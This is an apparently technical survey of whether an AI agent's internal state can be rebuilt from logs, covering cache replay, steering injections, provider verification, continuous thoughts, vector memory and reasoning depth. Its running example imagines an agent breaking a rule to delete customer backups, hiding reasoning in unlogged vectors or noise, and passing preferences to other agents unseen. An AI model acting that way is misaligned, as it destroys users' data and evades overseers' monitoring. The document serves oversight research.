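When Karvonen and colleagues fed in the logged text and used the original random seed, the token the model sampled matched the logged token more than 98% of the time. If each token had an independent 2% chance of differing, a rerun that generated its own text would reproduce a 100-token passage only about 13% of the time, because $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$. With the log, a mismatch at one token doesn't change what the model reads next.

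Rounding errors still build up in the cache. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) measured them in the model's last layer over 2,000 queries and found that they grew only moderately with the length of the text. But its texts ran to about 2,000 tokens, and an agent's log could be hundreds of times longer.

A cache that is off by about 1% is probably good enough for a probe looking for a strong signal, although these studies didn't test probes. Rounding causes more trouble when an engineer edits the log to see what the agent would have done. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) studied this kind of experiment by replacing single tokens in solutions to maths problems, at points where the model had been unsure, and estimating whether each replacement made a correct answer more or less likely.

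In the main test, restarting from the text instead of the saved cache changed the sign of the estimate in 33.8% of cases, mostly to or from zero. But two restarts from the same saved cache also disagreed in 15.1% of cases. With batch-invariant kernels, both figures fell to exactly zero. The errors roughly cancelled out, so they shouldn't push an agent consistently towards any aim. Still, an engineer who deletes a web page from the log and sees the agent stop deleting backups should repeat the replay several times, with and without the page, before concluding that the page was the cause.

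### When the server trims the cache

Servers often save memory by compressing the cache or evicting part of it. Qasim and colleagues compared their method with five eviction schemes, including H2O, which keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, and StreamingLLM, which keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Other systems keep every token but store its keys and values with fewer bits.

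If $c$ is the server's trimming rule, the state becomes

$$s_t = c\big(f(s_{t-1}, x_t)\big)$$

As long as $c$ is fixed and the engineer knows it, this is just another update rule, and the earlier proof still works. But a server might evict more when it is short of memory. The rule then has a second input, the server's load $m_t$, which the log of the conversation doesn't contain:

$$s_t = c\big(f(s_{t-1}, x_t),\, m_t\big)$$

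A replay without eviction can mislead an inspector about an agent. Suppose the company's instructions told the agent to keep all customer backups, the server evicted the cache entries for that line at step 200, and the agent had broken the rule by step 250. After the eviction, the agent could no longer look back at the rule, although later entries might still carry some of its influence. A full replay to step 250 would restore the missing entries, so the inspector might conclude that the agent had ignored a rule it could still see.

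Comparing outputs doesn't reliably catch this. *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026), which studies how to update a cache after someone edits the text, cautions that recovering the model's output probabilities isn't the same as recovering the cache.

### When something enters without passing through the text

Even a perfect text log doesn't record changes someone makes directly to the model's vectors. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) made such changes to an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They created steering vectors for nine concepts, such as cats, truth and programming, by comparing the model's activations on prompts that mentioned the concept with those on neutral prompts. Adding the "cat" vector while the model writes makes it talk about cats.

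In the main experiment, the researchers fixed the first message and the model's reply in advance, so steering couldn't change the words. They steered the model by adding a vector to layers 21 to 42 of its 64 layers while it cached this first turn, then removed the vector. In the second turn, they asked whether someone had injected a concept and measured the probability that it would answer "yes". When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised this probability from about 0.8% to 39.9%. Without the document, the probability rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

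The cache also held information about which concept it was. The researchers gave the model a list of the nine concepts and read its choice from one of its last layers. With the prompt that worked best, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to introspection. The injection also shifted the model's answers to some confusing but unrelated questions, by up to 25.8 percentage points, so part of the effect may be a general disturbance. The disagreement matters little for replay, because the cache must have carried the difference either way. The text was the same with and without the injection, and the steering had stopped before the question.

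A cache rebuilt from the text alone would therefore lack the injected content. This is an inference, since the researchers didn't rebuild the cache this way, but their runs without an injection are effectively equivalent. An engineer who replayed the conversation could expect a "yes" about 0.8% of the time and would see no sign that anything was missing. To reproduce the original state, they would also need the steering vector, its strength, and the layers and tokens where it was added.

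An agent that acts only by writing tokens can't inject a vector into its own cache unless it has gained control of its server. The server's operator or an intruder could. Some designs also feed in vectors during normal operation. In *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), the model receives each generated token together with a hidden vector from the previous token, so an ordinary pass over the logged tokens doesn't reproduce its cache.

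### Who has the complete log?

If the company runs an open model on its own machines, it can keep the weights, the log and the server's settings. A company that rents a closed model has much less. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that the provider may withhold things such as the weights, hidden system prompts, tool templates and the model's chain of thought. The customer typically gets the visible response and some usage figures, such as the number of reasoning tokens. They might know that the agent wrote 4,000 hidden tokens at step 40 but be unable to read them.

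A provider can also send hidden reasoning to the customer in encrypted form, which the customer returns with the next request. The customer can't read the encrypted text or use it for a replay. The provider can decrypt it but might not keep a copy. If it doesn't, and the customer deletes the encrypted text, nobody has the complete log any more.

Compaction, where a system replaces an old part of the context with something shorter, causes a similar problem. Everything the agent does afterwards depends on the exact replacement, so an engineer can't rebuild the later state from the original conversation alone. They need the replacement, in a form the model can read. Song's method for checking providers, described below, doesn't yet cover compaction by a separate model.

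Whoever holds the log also has to protect it from changes. If someone deletes the sentence about backups from step 40, a replay will still run and produce a state that fits the edited text. One protection is to compute a hash after every step, a short code that changes if the text changes, and store it where neither the agent nor its operators can alter it. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), a paper about checking AI providers' bills, cites a proposal that combines secure logging with checks of the computation and audits for users. Comparing hashes can reveal later edits, but not whether the log was accurate when it was written.

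### Checking a provider by recomputation

Several methods repeat some of the computation to test whether a provider ran the model it advertised. They have to tolerate ordinary rounding errors while still detecting real changes.

In TOPLOC, the provider saves a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's last layer every 32 tokens, made from the 128 largest values. The verifier runs the same model over the whole text at once and compares the values. For BF16, Ong and colleagues reject a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 values have a different exponent, the part of a number that sets its rough size. They also reject it if the remaining digits differ by a mean of more than 10 units or a median of more than 8.

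Across different GPUs and attention software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. When the researchers secretly added instructions to the prompt, runs had at least 67, even for a short instruction to praise tacos. The method raised no false alarms and missed no changes in their tests. However, they chose the limits after seeing the error statistics from these tests, so the error rate on new data could be higher. They also expect small changes to the prompt or weights to be much harder to detect, and they didn't test compressed caches.

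*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to check work from untrusted computers while training a model. Verification was up to 100 times faster than generating the text.

A fingerprint has a basic limitation, which Karvonen and colleagues point out. A provider could write any text it likes, run the correct model over it and produce a valid fingerprint. The check would show that the text and the internal state belong together, but not that the model chose the text. Their Token-DiFR method addresses this by using the original random seed. For each possible token $i$, the model produces a score $\ell_i$, and the sampler adds a random number $g_i$ from the seed, multiplied by the temperature $T$, which controls how random the choice is. The token with the highest total wins. The verifier recomputes the totals and measures how far the provider's token $t^*$ falls below the verifier's own winner $\hat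 t$:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

If the provider wrote "snapshots" with a total of 7.30 and the verifier's winner is "instances" with 7.31, the gap of 0.01 could easily come from rounding. A gap of 3 would be suspicious. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens, and the researchers allowed false alarms on 1% of honest batches. Token-DiFR detected a switch to 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but it typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a cache compressed to 8 bits. With one mixture-of-experts model, it could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 when the hardware matched, but not on mixed types of GPU.

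A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal vectors and needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit weights. However, fingerprints from the last layer can miss changes in earlier ones. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes attacks that alter earlier layers while leaving the last one almost unchanged. This could matter for hidden aims because, in the steering experiment, the signs of injection were strongest a few layers before the end and then faded.

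TOPLOC and DiFR require the verifier to have the weights, so customers of a closed model can't use them. Newer methods try to avoid this requirement by having the provider commit to something in advance. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the provider commits to a record of the model's internal features before it knows what the verifier will ask. Otherwise, the provider could serve customers with a cheaper model and use the real one only to pass the checks. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses cryptographic proofs for a sample of the model's layers. Both authors work for a company that plans to deploy the method.

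Song's method also uses cryptographic proofs and keeps the weights, hidden prompts and hidden reasoning secret. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights and settings, then proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation were correct to within rounding error. For a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, generating a proof took about 450 seconds on a GPU, and checking it took about 10 milliseconds.

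By default, though, Song's guarantee applies only if at least half of the computation, or half of the generated tokens, is wrong. Lowering this threshold to a tenth makes the proofs require about 6.6 times the resources. The steering experiment changed 22 of 64 layers, about a third, during a single turn, so a similar injection could fall outside the default guarantee.

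## How do continuous thoughts and memory vectors work, and can they be recomputed?

Some designs feed vectors back to the model on every run, store them for later sessions or pass them to other agents. The text log doesn't include these vectors. Whether an engineer can still recompute them depends on what they were calculated from, which differs between designs.

### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, whose name comes from "chain of continuous thought". They built it on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The model has two modes. In language mode it picks tokens as usual. A marker after the question starts latent mode, in which the last layer's vector takes the place of the next token's embedding, and a second marker ends it. If the markers are tokens $x_i$ and $x_j$, the model's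 input is

$$e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i),\; h_i, h_{i+1}, \dots,\; e(x_j), \dots$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$ and each $h$ is a continuous thought. A small classifier can decide when to stop thinking, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well, and Hao and colleagues mostly used that.

The model first learned from full written solutions. Later stages of training replaced the first step of each solution with one or two continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on until no written reasoning remained.

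Continuous thoughts let training work backwards from an error in the answer, through every thought, to calculate how each number in each thought should have been different. This method, called backpropagation, works because a continuous thought changes smoothly. When a program picks a token instead, a tiny change in the model's last vector usually makes no difference and occasionally swaps one word for another, so training has no gradual effect to follow. Training on $n$ thoughts is slow because it takes $n+1$ forward passes in a row.

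This training also affects what the thoughts mean. Hao and colleagues point out that their objective rewards a thought for helping to predict the text that follows, not for preserving the sentence it replaced. Sheffield and colleagues think backpropagating through a reasoning step is especially likely to make that step hard to monitor, because the vectors can drift towards something that has no meaning to a person.

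Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on school maths problems (GSM8k), simple logic problems (ProntoQA) and their own logic puzzles with many false trails (ProsQA). The numbers in brackets are the average number of tokens generated, including continuous thoughts.

| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
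| Same gradual training, no thoughts | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |
| Answer only | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |

These scores are of historical interest now. On the logic puzzles, the model in the third row, which went through the same gradual training but had no continuous thoughts, did almost as well as Coconut, so most of the gain came from the training schedule. In maths, continuous thoughts raised the score by 12.5 percentage points, but written reasoning was still better.

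Hao and colleagues also examined what the thoughts contained by interrupting latent mode early and making the model write its next step. In one puzzle about made-up creatures, the model gave its highest probability, 33%, to "lempus" after one thought. After two thoughts, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which was on a different branch of the puzzle. They interpret this as a search that keeps several options open. A continuous thought in the cloud-bill agent could likewise give some weight to deleting snapshots and some to resizing servers before the log showed which the agent would choose.

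### The full-bandwidth transformer

Coconut replaces some tokens with vectors. In August 2026, researchers from Microsoft and two universities presented the full-bandwidth transformer, which keeps every token and combines it with a vector.

It addresses a limit of ordinary transformers. Layer 5 at a new token can read what the lower layers worked out about earlier tokens, but not what layer 20 worked out. The written token is the only route from the top of the stack back to the bottom. *Full-bandwidth transformer* adds a second route, by making the next input

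$$u_t = (W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the last layer's vector from the previous step, $e_t$ is the embedding of the token the model just wrote, and $W^H$ and $W^G$ are fixed matrices. The function $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The token therefore scales down each entry of $W^H h_{t-1}$ by its own factor. If an entry is 3.0 and its factor is 0.5, then 1.5 goes into the model.

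The researchers run all the tokens of a text in parallel several times, because training such a model one token at a time would take far too long. Each pass takes the vectors from the previous pass, shifts them one position to the right and combines them with the tokens. The model is trained as an ordinary transformer for the first three quarters of training, and the repeated passes are used only in the last quarter.

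The models have one billion parameters. After instruction tuning, a model with feedback trained on 400 billion tokens scored 70.7% on GSM8k. A standard transformer scored 68.4% when trained on the same amount of text and 70.1% when trained on a trillion tokens. On HumanEval, a programming test, the model with feedback scored 46.4%, compared with 44.9% and 50.0% for the two standard models. These gains are modest, and training with feedback took 1.5 times as much computation as standard training on the same amount of text. But feedback slowed the model by only 2.3% in use, so a developer would have little reason to turn it off.

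Another experiment tested what information the fed-back vector can carry. The model read a snippet such as "required = 4, completed = 9", then up to 256 irrelevant lines, and then "Status:". In an ordinary transformer, the final colon enters the lowest layer as the same embedding whatever came before, so a probe there could only guess whether the job was finished. With the fed-back vector added, the probe was right 99.6% of the time. The researchers caution that the model might not use this information, but the result suggests that the fed-back vector would be a sensible place for an inspector to probe.

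They also acknowledge that the design makes written reasoning harder to monitor and suggest probes as a remedy. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), a follow-up from November, passes back the outputs of individual components within the layers as well as the final vector.

### Mixtures of tokens

A model can also feed back something between a token and a free vector. In soft thinking, the program calculates the usual probability $p_i$ of every token, but instead of drawing one token, it averages their embeddings:

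$$h = \sum_i p_i\, e_i$$

If the model gives "snapshots" a probability of 60% and "instances" 40%, its next input is 0.6 times the first word's embedding plus 0.4 times the second's. This weighted average is called a soft token.

Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters to reason this way for hundreds of steps, compared with six for Coconut. On maths problems, these models did about as well as models trained with ordinary tokens when given one attempt, and better on average when given 32. The best results came from training with soft tokens and then running the model with ordinary ones. A model deployed like that leaves a normal log, from which its state can be rebuilt as usual.

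A saved mixture is easier to interpret than a Coconut thought because it amounts to a list of words with percentages, but the list can mislead. Sheffield and colleagues don't count mixtures as readable text, because a sum of several embeddings has no clear equivalent in natural language and such sums don't occur in pretraining.

### Invented tokens

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes a design with the opposite combination of properties. In its abstract chain of thought, the model reasons in ordinary discrete tokens, but 64 of them are new and initially have no meaning. In the paper's illustration, the reasoning for a problem about a car journey begins "C AE F A BB D" and leads to the correct answer, 120 km.

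The model learns to use these tokens in stages. It is first trained on a problem, a written solution, a string of random new tokens and the answer. The researchers block attention from the answer to the written solution, so anything useful in the solution can reach the answer only through the new tokens. Next, the model learns to produce the tokens from the problem alone. After three rounds of this, reinforcement learning rewards token strings that lead to good answers.

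With Qwen3-8B, this method scored 90.8% on a set of 500 maths problems, using an average of 144 tokens for reasoning and answer together. The same model trained to reason in words scored 92.6% with 1,671 tokens. On harder science questions, the scores were 50.5% and 51.5%, respectively.

The order of the invented tokens matters. Shuffling them lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, about what the model had scored before any of this training. Some tokens also became far more common than others, as some words are in natural languages. Both findings suggest the model had learned something like a code.

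An engineer can log this code in full, and feeding "C AE F A" back into the model rebuilds its cache exactly as English words would. A chain also holds little information. The model can write at most 128 tokens, each chosen from 64 options (6 bits), for a total of at most about 768 bits. But nobody can read the code, so Sheffield and colleagues exclude it from readable text too.

### Vectors as memory

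Most memory systems for agents store text, but the one in *Memorilla* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) stores vectors. A separate encoder model with fixed weights turns each document or past conversation into vectors once. When a question comes in, a trained module reads all the stored vectors and produces 16 new ones, which go into the language model's input before the question as if they were the embeddings of 16 tokens. On FactKG, a fact-checking test, the model scored 84.3% with this memory and 80.4% when it read all the documents in full.

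Fallahpour and colleagues also gave the memory to an agent in a text adventure game. The system stored each turn and consulted the store before the next one. The agent succeeded in 24.2% of games, compared with 18.6% when it had its whole history as text, and it returned less often to rooms it had already explored.

People can't read these vectors, but an engineer can recompute them. The stored vectors depend only on the source text and the fixed encoder, and the 16 new ones depend on the stored vectors, the question and the trained module. Memorilla's memory is therefore derived state as long as somebody keeps the source text, but not if the company deletes old conversations to protect privacy and keeps the vectors.

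Some other systems store a language model's own hidden states or cached keys and values. Fallahpour and colleagues point out that this ties the memory to that one model. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) describes stores that persist when the context is reset and then change selectively with experience. Each version of such a store may depend on the previous one, which would make it harder to rebuild.

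### Vectors as messages

When several agents use the same model, one can pass its key-value cache to another. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a system called LatentMAS, in which the first agent sends its whole cache and the second continues from it as if it had computed the cache itself. According to *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), the cache covers both the sender's prompt and its continuous thoughts. That paper's newer system, KITE, sends only one layer's cache to save bandwidth.

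Agents that run different models need to convert their caches to share them. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, trained a 13 MB adapter that compresses one model's cache and converts it for another. When the two models had different contexts, using the adapter was 8.5 times faster than exchanging text.

Suppose one agent reads a company's invoices and another changes its servers. A preference for deleting backups could pass from the first to the second inside a cache without appearing in any message. An engineer would need both agents' logs and weights to regenerate what was sent. Even that wouldn't reveal whether someone altered the cache on the way. *KVMARK* tries to solve this problem with a watermark that breaks when anyone changes the cache.

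### How much more can a vector carry than a token?

*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares about 15 bits per token with 40,960 bits per vector. A token from a vocabulary of 32,768 carries at most 15 bits, because $2^{15} = 32{,}768$. A vector of 2,560 16-bit numbers has $2{,}560 \times 16 = 40{,}960$ bits, about 2,700 times as many. The full-bandwidth transformer has a larger vocabulary and shorter vectors, so its ratio is closer to 1,500.

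These figures are upper limits, and a model probably uses much less of a vector than its storage size suggests. Butt and colleagues added random noise to every soft token, about a third as large as the embeddings themselves, and the models still learned to solve maths problems. Noise of that size drowns out the finer digits. A standard formula for noisy channels gives a rough idea of what remains:

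$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{0.33^2}\right) \approx 1.7 \text{ bits per number}$$

That is about 4,300 bits for a vector of 2,560 numbers, a tenth of the headline figure but still hundreds of times more than a token carries.

The comparison also covers only one route for information. A transformer that writes every thought as text already passes a lot of hidden information from token to token through its cache, about a million bits per token in Llama-3.1-8B. Continuous thoughts add the wide route it lacks from its upper layers back to its lower ones.

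If the log and the weights completely determine a vector, someone who has both can recompute every bit of it, however large it is.

### Replaying a chain of thoughts

People often say that continuous thoughts can't be recovered because they never appear in the log. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes the process as a recursion in which each thought is a function of the previous one, with no random term. If we add the logged text $x$, the rule is

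$$z_{k+1} = g(z_k, x)$$

The model computes the first thought, $z_1$, from the text alone. It computes each later thought from only the text and the thoughts before it, including those it reads through the cache, so every thought is determined by the text alone. The same argument worked for the key-value cache. Butt and colleagues state that, without noise, the whole chain is a deterministic function of the prompt.

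So if the cloud-bill agent thinks in latent mode and then writes "Next: list snapshots", the engineer can load the same weights, feed in the log up to where latent mode began, and let the model think again. The log needs to show where latent mode began and how many thoughts there were, but it needn't contain the thoughts. The engineer can also repeat the run with the web page about saving money removed from the log and see whether the thoughts change.

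This is slower than replaying text, because the computer needs each thought before it can start on the next. Mamba's method of combining steps can't speed this up, because $g$ is an entire transformer and isn't linear in $z_k$. The latent parts of a run therefore take about as long to replay as they took to generate.

The argument depends on $g$ staying the same and on $x$ being complete, and in practice either condition can fail.

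The model's weights may have changed since the log was recorded. If a provider updates its model on Tuesday, running the new version on Monday's log will produce different thoughts. Vectors saved on Monday will still exist, but regenerating them requires the old weights.

Some of the inputs may be missing. Suppose an agent updates its memory at the end of each session, so that

$$m_n = F(m_{n-1}, x_n)$$

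where $x_n$ is the log of session $n$. The memory after Wednesday's session then depends on the logs from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. If the company deletes Monday's log, the other two can't replace it, even if they are complete. A saved copy of the vectors from Monday evening would solve this. Messages between agents cause the same difficulty. If five agents exchange caches and one of them belongs to a supplier that keeps no log, the engineer may be unable to regenerate the thoughts of the other four.

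The two remaining obstacles are rounding errors and random noise.

### Do small errors grow?

Rounding may be a bigger problem for continuous thoughts than for text. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared programs for running language models and found that their probabilities differed slightly even where they picked the same tokens. With text, such a difference remains only in the cache, because both runs read the same next token. With soft tokens, the difference also changes the next input. A replay might read a mixture of 60.1% of one token and 39.9% of another where the original run read 60.0% and 40.0%, and there is no logged token to correct it.

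A made-up example shows how serious this could be. Suppose the replay starts with an error of $10^{-7}$, roughly the precision of FP32, and every step doubles it. After 20 steps the error is

$$10^{-7} \times 2^{20} \approx 0.1$$

If the numbers in the vector are around 1, that is an error of 10%. An error that starts at 1%, which is common in BF16, would pass 10% at the fourth step. But errors can also shrink. If every step halves the error it inherits and adds 1% of its own, the total never exceeds 2%, because $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$.

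*Full-bandwidth transformer* reports both kinds of behaviour. When the researchers trained a model with at most two passes over each text, its vectors became unstable if they ran more passes than that. Using three passes for 3% of the training batches kept the vectors stable for 1,000 passes. With twice as much training text, the same recipe failed and the researchers had to add more passes. So whether errors die out depends on training details that an inspector may not know.

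In the same paper, the researchers measured replay error directly. They recorded four maths solutions, averaging 420 tokens, that the model had written with feedback on. They then tried to rebuild the cache from the logged tokens, without the vectors, by making several parallel passes over the text.

| Method | Error in keys | Error in values |
|---|---|---|
| Three passes | 1.17% | 1.22% |
| Four passes | 1.08% | 1.09% |
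| One pass with the original vectors supplied | 0.99% | 0.95% |

The last row shows the ordinary rounding error of parallel replay, which remains even when nothing is missing. Three or four passes came close to this limit, and further passes hardly helped. After three passes, the rebuilt cache gave the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. The error is close to the 1.2% that Lorup measured for an ordinary transformer.

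This is good news for inspectors, but it comes from four short texts and one small model. The model also received a logged token at every step, which would have helped keep the replay accurate. Coconut's thoughts have no such help, and the literature seems to have no comparable measurement for a chain of pure continuous thoughts. If errors doubled at every step, six thoughts would turn an error of $10^{-7}$ into less than $10^{-5}$, but an error of 1% into 64%, so numerical precision could matter a lot.

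An engineer can probably avoid the problem by replaying one token at a time, which is slower. Lorup's replay matched the live run bit for bit when it did this on the same machine. Continuous thoughts have to be computed one step at a time anyway, so their replay should match exactly if the hardware, software and batch conditions are the same.

### Why developers add noise

Repeatability is useful to an inspector, but it gets in the way of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problem several times, and training strengthens whatever the better attempts did. Ramji and colleagues use a common version of this, which scores attempt $k$ by comparing its reward $R_k$ with the average for the group:

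$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the thoughts come out the same every time and the model always picks the most probable answer, all the attempts are identical. Every $A_k$ is then zero and the model learns nothing. Sampling the answer at random would add some variety, but the thoughts would still be the same. Users benefit from variety as well when they run a model many times and keep the best result.

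Sampling provides variety in both ordinary tokens and the invented tokens of abstract chain of thought, and the log records the sampled tokens. Coconut does without this variety because it learns by backpropagation from written solutions. Reinforcement learning depends on variety, so developers who want to use it on continuous thoughts usually have to add noise.

Butt and colleagues add it to the averaged embedding:

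$$\tilde h = \sum_i p_i\, e_i + \sigma\, \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a vector of random numbers from a bell curve and $\sigma$ sets their size. The noise also gives each thought a definite probability, which falls with its distance from the noiseless average. Reinforcement learning needs this probability to make successful thoughts more likely.

*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) randomises the percentages in the mixture instead, and tries two ways of doing so, Dirichlet sampling and the Gumbel-Softmax method. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses the second of these for reinforcement learning. It explains that without noise, soft thinking can fall into a loop in which the model keeps following its most likely token and suppresses the alternatives. In the Gumbel-Softmax method, the program adds a random number $\varepsilon_i$ to the logarithm of each probability, divides by a temperature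 $\tau$, and converts the results back into percentages:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + \varepsilon_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + \varepsilon_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Suppose the temperature is 1, and "snapshots" at 60% gets a random number of 0.2 while "instances" at 40% gets 1.0. The new weights are about 40% and 60%, so the noise has reversed their order. With ordinary sampling, the log would show which word was chosen. Here both words go into the next step in proportions that depend on every random number, and none of this is recorded in the log.

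Noise matters to an inspector only if the system still adds it after training. The full-bandwidth transformer adds a little noise to the fed-back vector during training, for stability, but none in use. Butt and colleagues tested their models both with and without noise. If a system adds noise in use, the engineer can still replay it by saving the random seed, a single number from which the same program regenerates all the noise in the same order.

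Without the seed, the agent can make a random choice and keep it outside the log, which an agent with only derived state cannot do. Noise at step 40 might turn the agent from idle servers towards backups, and its later thoughts could carry that choice forward for as long as it writes nothing about it. An engineer who replays the log 100 times with fresh noise might find that the agent turns to backups in 30 of the runs. The engineer would learn that the agent was prone to this, but couldn't tell from the log up to that point whether it had happened in the original run.

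## How much unwritten reasoning can each kind of state contain?

The log and the weights determine a recurrent network's hidden state, but that state can still be the result of a lot of unwritten reasoning. Suppose the cloud-bill agent reads a file of 10,000 lines such as "server 4 forwards to server 9" and needs to know where requests to server 1 end up. The lines are in numerical order, and every server forwards to a higher-numbered one. A recurrent network can solve this by keeping one server number in its state, starting with 1. Whenever a line begins with that number, the network replaces it with the number at the end of the line. By the end of the file, the state could be the result of thousands of steps, each depending on the one before. An engineer could rebuild this state exactly, even though the agent wrote none of the steps down.

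### Text as the way back down

An ordinary transformer has less room for unwritten reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that any long enough chain of reasoning in a transformer has to pass through its written text, which serves as its working memory. A layer can read only what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens, so information moves up at least one layer each time it passes to a later token. A 60-layer model that did one reasoning step per layer would reach the top after 60 steps, and could return the result to the bottom layer only by writing a token.

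This shows that some of the reasoning must be in the text, but not that anyone can read it. To argue that people can, Korbak and colleagues add a second claim, that models tend to use words in their usual senses because they learn from human writing. They call the combined claim the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently hard tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought, and by default people can understand it.

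On easier tasks, a model may still think out loud from habit, but later training could remove that habit. Even on a hard task, the text could contain only harmless reasoning while the incriminating reasoning stays in the vectors. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms need long reasoning. The cloud-bill agent could probably decide to delete one backup in a single forward pass, but it would be much harder to plan in a single pass how to delete all of them over 300 steps without anyone noticing.

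### Measuring depth with circuits

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, quantified the bottleneck argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They used circuit depth, a measure from the mathematical study of how difficult problems are to compute. Counting layers would be simpler, but it isn't always clear what counts as a layer, and some layers do more computation than others.

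A circuit in this sense is a diagram of simple operations, called gates, with no loops. A gate can add or multiply two numbers, pick the larger or smaller, or apply a function to a single number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output, so gates that work in parallel don't add to it. Adding eight numbers takes a depth of three, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. In general, adding $n$ numbers takes a depth of $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.

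For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a total depth of 9. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function, which takes 2 levels. Each unit in the second layer needs one level to multiply, two to add the four products and one to apply the function, for a total of 4. The output applies no function, so it needs only 3.

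Many circuits can compute the same function $f$, and the definition uses the shallowest:

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \text{length}(P)$$

Here $C$ ranges over the circuits that compute $f$, and $P$ over the paths through each circuit. Taking the minimum means that a slow method doesn't make a problem look deep. For instance, the file of redirects has a shortcut. If every server looks up where its target forwards to, each entry in the list covers two redirects instead of one. Repeating this gives four, then eight, and more than 10,000 after 14 rounds. A transformer with enough layers could in principle use this shortcut.

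The definition also limits the size of the circuit. Otherwise, a giant table with the right output for every possible input would make any function look shallow. Finding the minimum depth is impractical, so published figures are upper bounds based on the best circuit that someone has worked out.

The researchers calculate *opaque* serial depth by marking some points in the circuit as interpretable and measuring the longest stretch of computation between them. If written tokens count as interpretable, a model that writes a million tokens of reasoning has the same opaque serial depth as its deepest single forward pass.

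Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a point is interpretable. An evaluator can test whether people, or another model standing in for them, can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the content at that point. The evaluator can also look at how the model was trained, because vectors and tokens it learned mainly by imitating or pleasing people are more likely to make sense to people than those it learned only for solving problems.

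### From transformers to opaque memory

The table gives Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bounds for four designs. $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens, $D$ the number of entries in each vector and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of continuous thoughts. $O$ means "up to a constant factor".

| Design | Bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its reasoning | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ |
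| Network with recurrent layers | $O((L + T)\log D)$ |
| Transformer with continuous thoughts | $O(L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Model with opaque memory | No bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

In a network with recurrent layers, moving to the next token no longer uses up a layer. A path can go up once per layer and sideways once per token, so with 60 layers and 100,000 tokens it has at most 100,060 moves. With continuous thoughts, a path can also return from the top layer to the bottom one and go through all 60 layers for every thought, so 100,000 thoughts allow 6 million moves.

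Opaque memory has no such limit, because in each session the system can load its saved vectors, process them further and save the result, making the chain longer. Sheffield and colleagues apply the same reasoning to agents that exchange vectors, where the longest chain of messages determines the depth. They also count weights that change during a run, since one forward pass could leave results in the weights for the next. They don't count ordinary training between runs.

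Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models by hand, with tokens as the interpretable points. At maximum text length, the models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters have depths of at most 4,490, 6,206, 8,754 and 11,662. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length matters even less. The depth of the smallest model is

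$$4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$$

so doubling the text adds 8. Only 4 of the model's 26 layers attend to the full text, and each of these adds up numbers across all the tokens twice.

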